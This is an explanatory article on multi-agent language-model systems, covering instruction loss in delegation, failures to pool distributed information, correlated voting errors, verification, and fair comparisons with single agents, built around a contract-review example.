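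An omission near the top affects every agent below it. If one middle agent leaves out the ban, 13 or 14 readers never receive it. If each handoff preserves an instruction 95% of the time, the instruction reaches a given reader 90% of the time after two handoffs and 77% after five.

Lin compares the swarm to a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a machine. A compiler preserves the meaning at every step, he writes, while the swarm "is probabilistic at every one." He doesn't measure how much meaning is lost. But he first wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave up because it went into "runaway spirals" and seemed unusually sensitive to literal and emphasized wording. A slight exaggeration in one brief could do more damage with such a model.

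The simplest defense is to give every instance the original request. Yang and colleagues did this for their logic puzzles, putting the full problem at the start of every context. In the 10-million-token review, copying a 1,000-token request into 215 briefs would add about 2% to the text the agents have to read. Yan's objection still applies because the request may not contain everything the lawyers meant.

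Zhang and colleagues tried stricter rules on a set of long reasoning problems. They told the root to copy each subquestion word for word, include the earlier answers it depends on, and check every answer before using it. GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% without recursion, 50.6% with recursion alone, and 65.6% with recursion and the rules. On the math problems, recursion alone lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, and adding the rules raised it to 32.0%. The rules also told the root how to split a problem, so it isn't clear how much the exact copying contributed.

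Agents in Cursor's swarm can share some information without passing it through the levels of delegation. They maintain a short guide to surprises they have run into, and the software gives it to every new agent at the start. The guide has a maximum number of lines, so the agents have to choose what to keep.

Repeated delegation also needs firm limits. If every instance may start ten others, the sixth level below the root can have a million instances. Zhang and colleagues limit the depth to at most three levels, but they leave rapidly growing costs to future work. A spending limit for each agent isn't enough if the number of agents can grow. It is safer to give the root a fixed budget and have each parent fund its children from its own share.

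Permissions can work the same way, with no child allowed to do more than its parent. Cursor loosened one such limit because its agents had been avoiding changes to core code even when it needed fixing. They may now make a small change outside their own area if they leave a comment explaining why. The ban on internet access in the SQLite test was stricter, because the agents had no way around it. The buyer's lawyers could protect their rule about suppliers just as strictly by giving the readers no email tool. Any of the 215 briefs might leave the rule out, but the reader still couldn't write to a supplier.

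## When no single instance holds the answer

In the contract review, two readers each hold half of the evidence about one cap. A group is worse off when every member's share of the evidence points to the same wrong answer. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile.

Suppose the buyer can afford only one of two manufacturers, A and B, and has three instances study the files. All three read the same summary, which lists three merits of A. Each also reads its own folder, which lists two merits of B that the other instances haven't seen. If every merit counts the same, each instance prefers A, because it knows of three merits of A and two of B. Together they know of six merits of B and three of A, so the group has distributed knowledge that B is better.

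The instances would vote unanimously for A. A discussion would end the same way if they only stated their preferences or repeated the summary. To get it right, each instance only has to mention one merit of B from its folder. Every instance then knows of four merits of B and switches to B.

The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced this kind of test in 1985. People in such groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows, partly because more people can bring it up. If each of three people has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up in 78% of discussions (1 − 0.6³), but a fact known to only one comes up in 40%. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis of 25 years of these studies. According to a summary by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in *Consilience*, groups discussed much more shared than private information and reached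 the right answer less often than groups whose members all had the full information.

### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave language models the same kind of test. In one task, four agents act as village leaders who must choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows something the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and the second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out West City and East Town, leaving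 North Hill, which people can still reach by car.

The full benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three by hand, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 was right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one agent's share. The agents don't know that their information differs, and they are instructed to write messages of one or two sentences.

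Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. When the facts were split among agents, they chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, slightly worse than random guessing among three options. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, at 67.1%, while GPT-5-Nano did not improve with discussion. Larger models, and models that reasoned better alone, weren't reliably better in groups.

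Li and colleagues also tested 24 groups of four people on three of the tasks. When the information was split, people improved from 12.5% before a 15-minute chat to 38.5% after it, and GPT-4.1 improved from 0.8% to 23.3%. When given all the facts, people scored 60.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 73.3%, so the model was better than people at using the facts but worse at pooling them.

Discussion seemed to help less as groups grew. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three, but by less than one point in groups of seven. This trend is rough, because the tests of larger groups had only five tasks per size, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

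To locate the failure, Li and colleagues had the software put everything each agent knew into its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The models could combine the facts once they had them, so the failure was in getting them shared. The starting scores are oddly low, since GPT-4.1 got about 34% and Gemini-2.5-Flash 55% with ordinary discussion on the full set of tasks. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the scores after disclosure are so high that the conclusion probably holds.

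### Silo-Bench

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, place the failure later, at the point where agents combine what they have received. Their 30 tasks resemble programming exercises, and software divides the data equally among 2 to 100 agents. The tasks come in three levels:

- At the first level, one agent can combine everyone's partial results, for example to find the largest number.
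- At the second, each agent mainly needs results from its neighbors, for example to compute running totals.
- At the third, any agent may need data from any other, for example to sort a list.

The 1,620 experiments covered three models, six group sizes and three ways of communicating (direct messages, broadcasts and shared files). The score is the share of agents that submit the right answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, averaging 62% on the first level and 12% on the third.

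The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B. The number in parentheses is the success rate of one agent with all the data. This rate also falls as the number of agents grows, because the total amount of data grows too.

| Agents | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% (97%) | 62% (90%) | 41% (80%) |
| 10 | 51% (77%) | 22% (73%) | 9% (60%) |
| 50 | 18% (33%) | 6% (30%) | 0% (27%) |
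| 100 | 10% (20%) | 5% (13%) | 0% (10%) |

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents actively exchange information but can't combine it. On the first level, DeepSeek's answers scored 88% with partial credit, while only 62% were fully correct. The researchers take this to mean that the agents had nearly all the information they needed. But partial credit measures how close an answer is, and an agent that never received one other agent's numbers can also come close.

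Their own logs are more mixed, with agents failing to collect the facts at least as often as they failed to combine them. They classified about 300 runs, half of which succeeded. In 112 runs, an agent submitted before it had heard from enough others. In one of these, an agent in a group of 100 submitted after receiving data from only 28. In 90 runs the agents submitted different answers, and in 86 an agent had all the data but still computed the wrong result. Many runs had more than one of these problems.

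The two benchmarks also differ in what the agents know. Liu and colleagues tell every agent that none of them has enough information alone, and each number in an agent's share obviously matters, so the agents have a reason to talk. Much of the difficulty is in the computation. In HiddenBench, a few facts settle the question, but the agents don't know that they are missing any. The contract review is closer to HiddenBench, because matching the amendment to clause 9 is easy for anyone who sees both.

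### When a leader emerges

In some Silo-Bench runs, one agent became a leader, which Liu and colleagues define as an agent that receives more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. Runs with a leader succeeded less often than runs without one, at 56.8% versus 62.1% on the first level, 23.5% versus 59.0% on the second, and 0% versus 33.3% on the third.

Liu and colleagues think the leader is overwhelmed by the amount of data, which is plausible. A leader needs only one number from each agent to find the largest, but to sort a list it has to collect all the numbers, order them and send the result back. Any mistake it makes then reaches every agent.

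But they didn't test this explanation. DeepSeek's agents used 7.5% of their context windows on average and never more than 77%, so the leaders didn't run out of room, though a long context can cause errors well before it is full. Large groups or especially hard tasks may produce both leaders and failures. Some prompts also suggested finding a coordinator, so not all the leaders emerged spontaneously. The result is a reason to be cautious about sending everything to one agent, but it doesn't show that removing the leader would have helped.

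### Why an agent can't tell what to send

Like the reader of contract 41, an agent can't judge which of its facts matter without knowing what the others hold.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a small example. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that they match. Combining those reports doesn't show whether the connectors match, but exchanging the connector types does.

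They measure what a group loses by exchanging probabilities instead of facts:

Δ = I(Y; U | S, P)

Y is the right answer, U is all the private facts, S is what everyone knows, and P is the agents' exact probabilities. The formula gives the information the facts would add for someone who already has the probabilities. In the connector example, this loss is one bit, which is all the uncertainty there was. In an experiment with several product specifications, combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

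Probabilities can be enough in other tasks. If three sensors measure the same machine and their errors are independent, a formula can combine their estimates without losing information. The contract readers face the same problem as in the connector example. The reader of contract 12 could report that it is 99% sure of the €2 million cap, and no estimate from the reader of contract 41 would reveal the mistake.

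Agents could avoid the problem by sending all their facts, but there may be too many to send. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent holds a table of K yes-or-no entries and the other knows which entry they need. If the first agent must send its message without knowing which entry that is, it needs on the order of K bits to be reliable. If the other agent asks first, the question takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, and the answer takes one. For 64 entries, that is 7 bits instead of 64.

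In the experiment, agents could send 64 tokens. Qwen3.5 models got all 100 cases right when they asked first, compared with 74 when the table holder sent as many labeled entries as would fit. Asking first no longer helped when software packed the whole table into a compact code. With 1,024 entries, the packed table still fit into 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model read it correctly in only 22 of 25 cases until it had more room to reason. A smaller Gemma model often left out its question, and did slightly worse when it asked (35 of 50) than when it didn't (37 of 50).

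Asking helps only if an agent knows there is a question to ask. In the contract review, the reader of contract 41 knows, because it has found a reference to an agreement that isn't in its folder. Its brief could include an instruction to report any such reference as a question. The orchestrator could then ask all 60 readers which of them has an agreement dated 3 March 2021, and the reader of contract 12 would answer.

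### The decentralized decision problem

Planning researchers have a general model of this situation, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) adapt it to language models in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*. The world is in some state that no agent fully sees. At each turn, every agent gets its own observation and writes a response, which may include messages to others. The responses together change the state and earn one reward for the whole team. The aim is to find policies, or rules for how each agent responds, that maximize the team's expected total reward.

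An agent's policy can use only that agent's own history. If hᵢ is the history of agent i and aᵢ its response, the probability of a set of responses is

π(a₁, …, aₙ | h₁, …, hₙ) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

No factor contains another agent's history.

Finding the best policies is extremely hard because an agent's best response to one history depends on what the other agents would do after every history they might have had. Suppose two agents each act five times, with two actions to choose from each turn and two possible observations between turns. A policy for one agent has to specify an action for each of 31 histories (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), so there are 2³¹ possible policies, or about 2 billion. The pair has more than 4 quintillion combinations of policies.

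In 2002 Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXP-complete even for two agents with a limited number of turns, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. The one-agent version is PSPACE-complete, which is also hard but generally believed to be much easier.

The proof is about finding the best policies in the worst cases. A real team needs only a good policy for its own task, so the proof doesn't mean that teams of language models must fail. The difficulty also depends on how much the agents can tell each other. If they could share everything they observe instantly and without penalty, they would all have the same history and could plan as one agent. HiddenBench comes close to this, because each agent has only a few short facts and telling everyone everything is an excellent policy, so the theorem can't explain the low scores there. The theorem matters more for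 the 60 contract readers, who can't send each other everything they have read, and it rules out an efficient method that always finds the best messages.

### What helps, and by how much

Better instructions help somewhat. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 scored about 23% with ordinary discussion, 36.7% when agents were told they might have different information, and 46.7% when they were told to share everything. The last score might have been higher without the limit of one or two sentences per message, since each agent in the evacuation task has eight facts.

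Disagreement can help too. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) tests agents that give a private answer and a public one in every round, and finds that discussion helps less when agents withhold dissent. But assigning one agent to always disagree doesn't reliably help. In the tests by Li and colleagues, instructing one of four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

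A fixed procedure for sharing information worked better. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. The table compares this procedure with other approaches on the 18 tasks with oddly low starting scores.

| Approach | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
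|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| One agent summarizes every round | 24.1% | 71.3% | not tested |
| Share facts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Software discloses everything first | 92.6% | 98.2% | not tested |

The disclosure procedure doesn't tell agents that their information differs. But it suits HiddenBench, where each agent has only one or two private facts to find, while a contract reader has 18 pages of them. A round of planning before the exchange raised DeepSeek's success rate on the hardest tasks in Silo-Bench only from 11.5% to 17.8%.

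Babu and colleagues use software to run the discussion. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is. The software measures how much the agents disagree, whether the last message added new evidence, and whether the group is becoming confident too early. A controller then chooses one of four moves: challenge the leading answer, ask for an explanation of a disagreement, request a new fact, or bring in an agent that has said little. It calls on the agent that disagrees most with the group for the first two moves, and on the agent that has spoken least for the other two.

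On HiddenBench, groups whose discussion was run by a controller with simple fixed rules averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with about 26% when agents took turns. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, scored only 43.1% with turn-taking, but it scored 100% with the controller. The controlled groups also scored 13 points higher on average than agents that had all the facts from the start, but those agents answered without discussion, while the groups had many more model calls to work through the evidence.

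The system also has a statistical check on each move. Babu and colleagues define a score for the state of the discussion and call the difference between a proposed move and the best available one its regret. They collect n regrets from practice discussions and set the limit at the kth smallest, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With 99 practice regrets and α = 0.1, the limit is the 90th smallest regret. If the new discussion resembles the practice ones, the proposed move's regret stays within the limit at least 90% of the time. When the regret exceeds the limit, the software replaces the move with the best one it found. To compute the regret, the software has to try every move and see how the agents react, which takes many extra model calls.

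This guarantee covers only one round at a time, and the score measures things like disagreement and repetition, so a group can satisfy it and still choose the wrong answer. For the same 12 models, the rule-based controller averaged 82% without the check, so the check made almost no difference to accuracy. Letting a model-based controller decide when to stop and vote didn't raise the average on HiddenBench either, which was 80% with or without this. On a set of travel-planning tasks, it improved results from 61.5% to 66.8% in the version without the check.

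Software can also share facts between agents without asking them to choose what to share. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026), two simulated agents do household tasks, and whenever they are in the same room, the software merges what they know about the objects in the house. Merging this knowledge reduced the number of steps by up to 25%, with little change in how often the agents succeeded. Asking each agent to predict its partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons.

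Even a right answer doesn't prove that the group pooled its facts. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, scored both the agents' answers and the shared record they left behind. In two comparisons, agents that split entirely reliable information among themselves were 7% and 12% less accurate on the immediate question than a model that had all of it, but the quality of their record was 34% lower in both. The researchers then had agents resolve contradictions, check each shared fact and rebuild the record before answering. In tests that also included misleading information, this improved the record by 83% on average and the answers by 18%. The buyer could therefore get a correct total for damages from notes that leave out much of what the readers found. If somebody later used those notes to check which suppliers can end their contracts early, the answer could be wrong.

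## How errors multiply and how they are caught

A mistake in shared notes does more damage when many later steps rely on it. Take a job with n steps that must all succeed, and assume that each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. The chance of finishing without an error is

pⁿ

A job with 1,000 steps, each right 99.9% of the time, succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At 99% per step, a job with just 100 steps has about the same success rate.

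Suppose each of ten steps in a chain is right in 95% of cases. If the errors fall at random, 60% of cases come out right from start to finish, but if they all fall on the same difficult cases, 95% do. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out value-added tax, gives this clustering as a reason why a chain can be more accurate than multiplying the step accuracies would suggest. A chain can also be less accurate than that, because handoffs add errors of their own.

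Agents also sometimes recover from mistakes. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found mistakes in 36.9% of successful research runs. The formula pⁿ describes a job that fails if any step is wrong, but most jobs can still succeed after some mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) measures how strongly one mistake tends to be followed by another. Its stickiness ratio divides the chance of a wrong step after a wrong one by the chance of a wrong step after a right one. If those chances were 20% and 2%, the ratio would be 10.

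### A million steps without an error

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reported that a system of language models had made every move correctly.

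They gave each move to a separate agent with an empty context. The agent saw:

- the rules of the puzzle and the required answer format
- a procedure: if the previous move left the smallest disk alone, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it
- the previous move
- the current position of all 20 disks

Each agent had to return one move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next agent. Few tasks are this easy to hand over. Three short lists of numbers hold everything that matters about half a million earlier moves, so a correct message leaves out nothing the next agent needs.

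The software discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the format, for example by leaving out a disk, and requested another. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that confused agents tended to write long or malformed answers. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for shorter ones. One agent thought it could move a disk that had another disk on top of it, so it found three legal moves where there should have been one. It kept going over the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

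Several agents attempted the same move, and each surviving answer counted as a vote. The software accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other.

The chance that this vote gets a step right is easy to work out if there are only two candidate answers and the votes are independent. Say each vote is correct with probability p. If the correct answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes, so that particular sequence of votes has probability pʷ⁺ᵏ(1−p)ʷ. Now reverse every vote. The wrong answer wins instead, and the reversed sequence has probability pʷ(1−p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The original sequence is (p/(1−p))ᵏ times as likely as its reversal, whatever w is. Since every winning sequence has such a reversal, the correct answer is (p/(1−p))ᵏ times as likely to win as the wrong one. The two chances add up to 1, which gives

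P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle.

| Lead required (k) | Votes per step, on average | Whole puzzle, if p = 0.99 | Whole puzzle, if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 | about 2 | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 | about 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | about 4 | 99% | more than 99.99% |

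At p = 0.99, increasing the required lead k from 3 to 4 takes a third more computation and raises the chance of success from 34% to 99%. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting works this well only because the steps are tiny. If each agent made 1,000 moves at p = 0.99, it would get the whole sequence right about once in 23,000 attempts, so the software would almost never receive two correct answers to match.

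For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. They set k to 3, the smallest value they estimated would give at least a 95% chance of success, which meant at least 3.1 million model calls. In tests on a sample of moves, the reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors, but the small model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. They projected an even lower cost for gpt-oss-20B, but the service that ran it was less reliable.

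The experiment tested only whether agents could carry out a known procedure. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a short program could solve the puzzle. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the announcement from the company behind most of the work, calls the result "flawless execution of a known plan". In a preliminary follow-up, agents proposed and voted on ways to split up multiplication problems. They got every product of two five-digit numbers right and reached 95% accuracy with six-digit numbers, but multiplication also has a textbook procedure. Nobody has shown that voting can find a good way to divide an unfamiliar job, though steps this small would at least be easy for a person to check.

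### Copies that make the same mistake

The formula assumes that each vote is independent of the others. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running 10,000 sample moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. If the second run had always failed on the same moves as the first, about ten moves would have gone wrong both times.

In the full run, however, more moves started with two wrong votes than would be expected if the agents' errors were independent, especially when the software repaired malformed answers instead of discarding them. Move 10,241 took 18 votes. The agents that got it wrong read one peg's list from the wrong end and mistook the largest disk for the top one. They all proposed the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position in two different ways, so the software counted their votes as two separate answers. A line of code comparing disk sizes would have rejected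 both.

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use a simple model of shared mistakes. With probability ρ, all agents give the same vote, and otherwise they vote independently. If a single agent is wrong with probability e, and an independent committee of the same size would be wrong with probability E, the real committee is wrong with probability

ρe + (1 − ρ)E

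Adding agents reduces E but doesn't affect ρe. With e = 10% and ρ = 0.3, even a huge committee is wrong 3% of the time. At an error rate of 1% per vote, an even chance of solving the million-step puzzle requires ρ to be below about 1 in 15,000, so copies of the model must have shared very few mistakes on it.

In *Odds Law* (2026), a proof shows that such a floor exists only if shared circumstances sometimes make most of the agents wrong. If a hard case merely brings them closer to 50%, more votes will still settle it, as they did with move 10,241. A common way to express the slowdown is the effective number of votes:

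N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In an example from *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), eight attempts with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3 independent ones (1/ρ).

The floor also depends on how mistakes are shared. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) assumes that each agent has a hidden tendency to err, that these tendencies follow a bell curve, and that ρ is the correlation between them. For a very large committee the error rate is then

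Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With e = 10%, the floor is about 1% at ρ = 0.3 and about 9% at ρ = 0.9.

Shared errors do more harm when votes pass through several layers, as in repeated delegation. Suppose every agent in a tree takes a majority vote of the three agents below it. If their answers are only slightly better than chance, each layer multiplies that small advantage by

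γ(1.5 − 0.5ρ)

according to the theory from Liu, Kong and Pei. Here γ is the reliability of a message, equal to 1 minus twice the chance that it flips a vote. If messages flip 15% of votes, γ is 0.7. Without shared errors the advantage then grows by 5% per layer, but with ρ = 0.3 it shrinks by about 5% per layer and a deep tree ends up guessing. Liu, Kong and Pei checked the theory only in simulations, so it doesn't show how much real team structures amplify errors.

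### How often models fail together

Measurements on real models vary a lot by task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested back-of-the-envelope numerical estimates. Errors from two runs of one model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 runs were equivalent to only 1.10 independent ones. Errors from different models still had a correlation of 0.591, which by the same formula makes 30 different models equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than unrelated models. Mistakes in the answer key could also make errors correlate, but removing the suspicious items changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

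On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote provided no way to identify which one. Multiple-choice questions inflate agreement somewhat because they offer only a few wrong answers.

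Unanimous agreement between different models is stronger evidence. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems. They were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, four of which the study counts as genuine shared errors. In one problem, all four counted the revolutions of an accelerating object in the same way and got 2,500, while the answer in the key was 3,536.

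Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to approve or reject cases. Predictions that allowed for shared errors matched the committees' results much better than predictions that assumed independent errors (R² of 0.967 against 0.840). A simple majority was also often the wrong rule. A committee should require more votes than that to approve a case if approving a bad one does more harm than rejecting a good one. Choosing the threshold by weighing these harms reduced losses by 13% even when errors were assumed to be independent. The overall reduction was 16%, so most of the gain seems to have come from weighing the harms.

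### What diversity adds

If copies share mistakes, it makes sense to use agents that differ. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of channels, which are sources of evidence that don't repeat each other. If each new channel reveals at least a fraction α of what is still missing, K channels leave at most (1 − α)ᴷ of the original uncertainty. With α = 0.5, three channels leave at most 12.5%. Sixteen agents that reason in the same way may provide little more than one channel.

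To estimate the number of channels without knowing the right answers, Yang and colleagues convert each agent's output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. They then calculate

K\* = 2ᴴ, with H = −Σ λⱼ log₂ λⱼ

where λⱼ is the share of the outputs' total weight that lies along the jth independent direction. K\* is 1 if all outputs are the same and n if n outputs have nothing in common.

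They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on seven sets of questions. The table shows the results for majority votes.

| Agents | Number needed to match 16 identical agents | Accuracy with that number | Best accuracy with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Same model, different personas | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

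Adding more identical agents stopped improving results at about four. The comparison favors mixed groups, though, because the scores for identical agents are averages over the three models. A mixed group can include the strongest of the three, so some of its lead may come from that model rather than from diversity. K\* also measures differences in wording and content, whether or not they are useful. On a set of school science questions, it rose only from 1.20 for identical agents to 1.52 for the most diverse ones, while accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.5%.

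Giving copies of one model different instructions seems to help little by itself. Personas raised the best accuracy by half a point, and *Model Capability Dominates* found that telling each voter to use a different strategy had no benefit on competition mathematics. Using different models helped more, but a mixed group can still be less accurate than its best member, as the Colombian questions show.

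Neither kind of diversity would protect the buyer from this error. Suppose only 20% of agents assigned to contract 12 would think to look in other folders for amendments. One agent then has a 20% chance of getting the cap right, but a vote with k = 3 has only a 1.5% chance, because voting favors the majority's answer whether or not it's correct. If the agents can open only folder 12, even sixteen different models will agree on €2 million, because they are all missing the same page. Some agent has to look at different material to catch the error.

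### What a checker can see

A verifying agent has the same limits as the agent it checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 44 failed runs in which a verifier had approved bad work. The first error was a wrong decision in 16 runs, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handoff in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a bad brief in 2. Each kind of error needs a different check. To catch a fabrication, the verifier has to trace the claim to its source. To catch a misread observation, it has to look at the files or web page again, and to catch a bad brief, it needs the user's original request.

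In 72% of the failed runs, something earlier in the trace contradicted the error, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. A reviewer that read the whole trace would therefore have had a chance to catch the error in most of the failed runs, although a contradiction is much easier to spot for someone who already knows what went wrong.

For the report on contract 12, the reviewer's view determines the result:

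| What the reviewer sees | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the report | A missing date or an unclear amount | A misquoted clause |
| The report and folder 12 | A misquoted clause | The amendment in folder 41 |
| The reader's full trace | A document it opened but ignored | A document it never opened |
| All 60 folders | The amendment | The amendment again, if it gets lost in 1,100 pages |

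Cursor compared similar views while developing its swarm. Lin writes that some reviewers saw the worker's full transcript, some only its output, and some only the codebase. The company also varied the reviewers' models, training and personalities. Lin concludes that "no single lens catches everything" but that reviewers with different blind spots catch more together. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, 9% get past both, whereas two reviewers with the same blind spots still miss 30%. Lin suspects that the reviews contributed a lot to the quality of the code, and he notes that they cost much less than the work they check. But he gives no figures for any type of reviewer, so the comparison doesn't show which view is worth paying for. A full transcript can also pass on the worker's assumptions, which Cognition avoided by giving its reviewer none of the coder's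 context.

Which agents the reviewers check also matters. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) looked for unsupported or badly cited sentences in three research systems. Components that summarized one document at a time usually made few mistakes, with error rates from 0.9% to 14.9%. Agents that combined material often did far worse. Those called researchers had error rates between 47% and 71%, and one orchestrator reached 92.5%. The study generally counts sentences without a citation as mistakes, so many of them may still be true. Even so, checking only the single-document summarizers would miss most of the problems in these systems.

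### Correct parts and a wrong whole

The finished result needs its own test, even when every step is checked. *Locating Hidden Failures* defines a silent failure as a run that doesn't solve the task but ends on a correct step, so checking the last step wouldn't reveal the problem. The contract review could fail in a similar way, with 60 accurate reports but a wrong total. Conversely, a strict local check would flag more than a third of the runs in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* that reached the right final answer.

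The SQLite experiment tested the assembled program. Each database query ran through parts written by different agents, so it could reveal parts that didn't fit together. Cursor also reviewed the code afterwards for shortcuts. But a failed query doesn't show which agent made the mistake. Passing the tests is also weak evidence of good design, since the old swarm, with Fable 5 as planner, wrote a bloated program that still passed every test.

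The compiler also automatically checked that the swarm's parts fit together. When an agent changed core code, everything that depended on the old version failed to compile. The agents responsible for those pieces then found the comment explaining the change and updated their own work, so no planner had to know in advance which parts depended on which.

A compiler can catch errors in code, but no automatic check fails when a report ignores a contract amendment. The buyer's lawyers have no answer key to test the total against. They could make a partial one by putting a few invented amendments in the wrong folders of a copy of the files and counting how many change the final figure.

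## Gains, costs and speed compared with one agent

The buyer's lawyers could also use the planted amendments to decide whether to split the review. They could give all 60 folders to a single instance and a copy to an orchestrator with 60 subagents, then count how many planted amendments each system catches. If the team caught more, the reason might be the split, or it might be that 61 instances do more work than one.

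### What to hold equal

Both systems should have the same model and tools. Beyond that, a comparison can't hold everything equal at once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, lists six resources that it could match:

- thinking tokens
- all tokens, including the ones agents read
- money
- elapsed time
- the number of independent attempts
- calls to outside tools and checkers

Suppose ten subagents work in parallel for an hour. A single agent gets one hour if the comparison is at equal elapsed time, or ten if it is at equal agent-hours. A lawyer with a deadline cares about the first comparison. Testing whether dividing the work helps in itself requires something closer to the second, as when Tran and Kiela matched thinking tokens.

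A comparison can be informative even if the team and the single agent use different amounts of the chosen resource. If the single agent does at least as well as the team while using no more, the team has no advantage. If the team does better than a single agent that used at least as much, it has beaten that agent, though a better single-agent method might still exist. If the team does better while using more, the comparison is inconclusive.

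Many published comparisons are of the last kind, because they set a team against one quick answer from one model. A better opponent is several answers from the same model and a vote among them. For K agents that debate for T rounds and read one another's latest messages, the number of single answers that would use the same number of tokens is

k = KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

where r is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to reads. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k is 20. A fair opponent for five debaters is therefore a vote among 20 answers.

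Whether a team of agents comes out ahead can depend on what it is compared with. In one study that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a five-agent debate 71.5%. But a vote among the five agents' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion lowered accuracy. Across nine studies, teams beat a single quick answer in 123 comparisons that also had a voting baseline, but in 53 of those they did not beat the vote.

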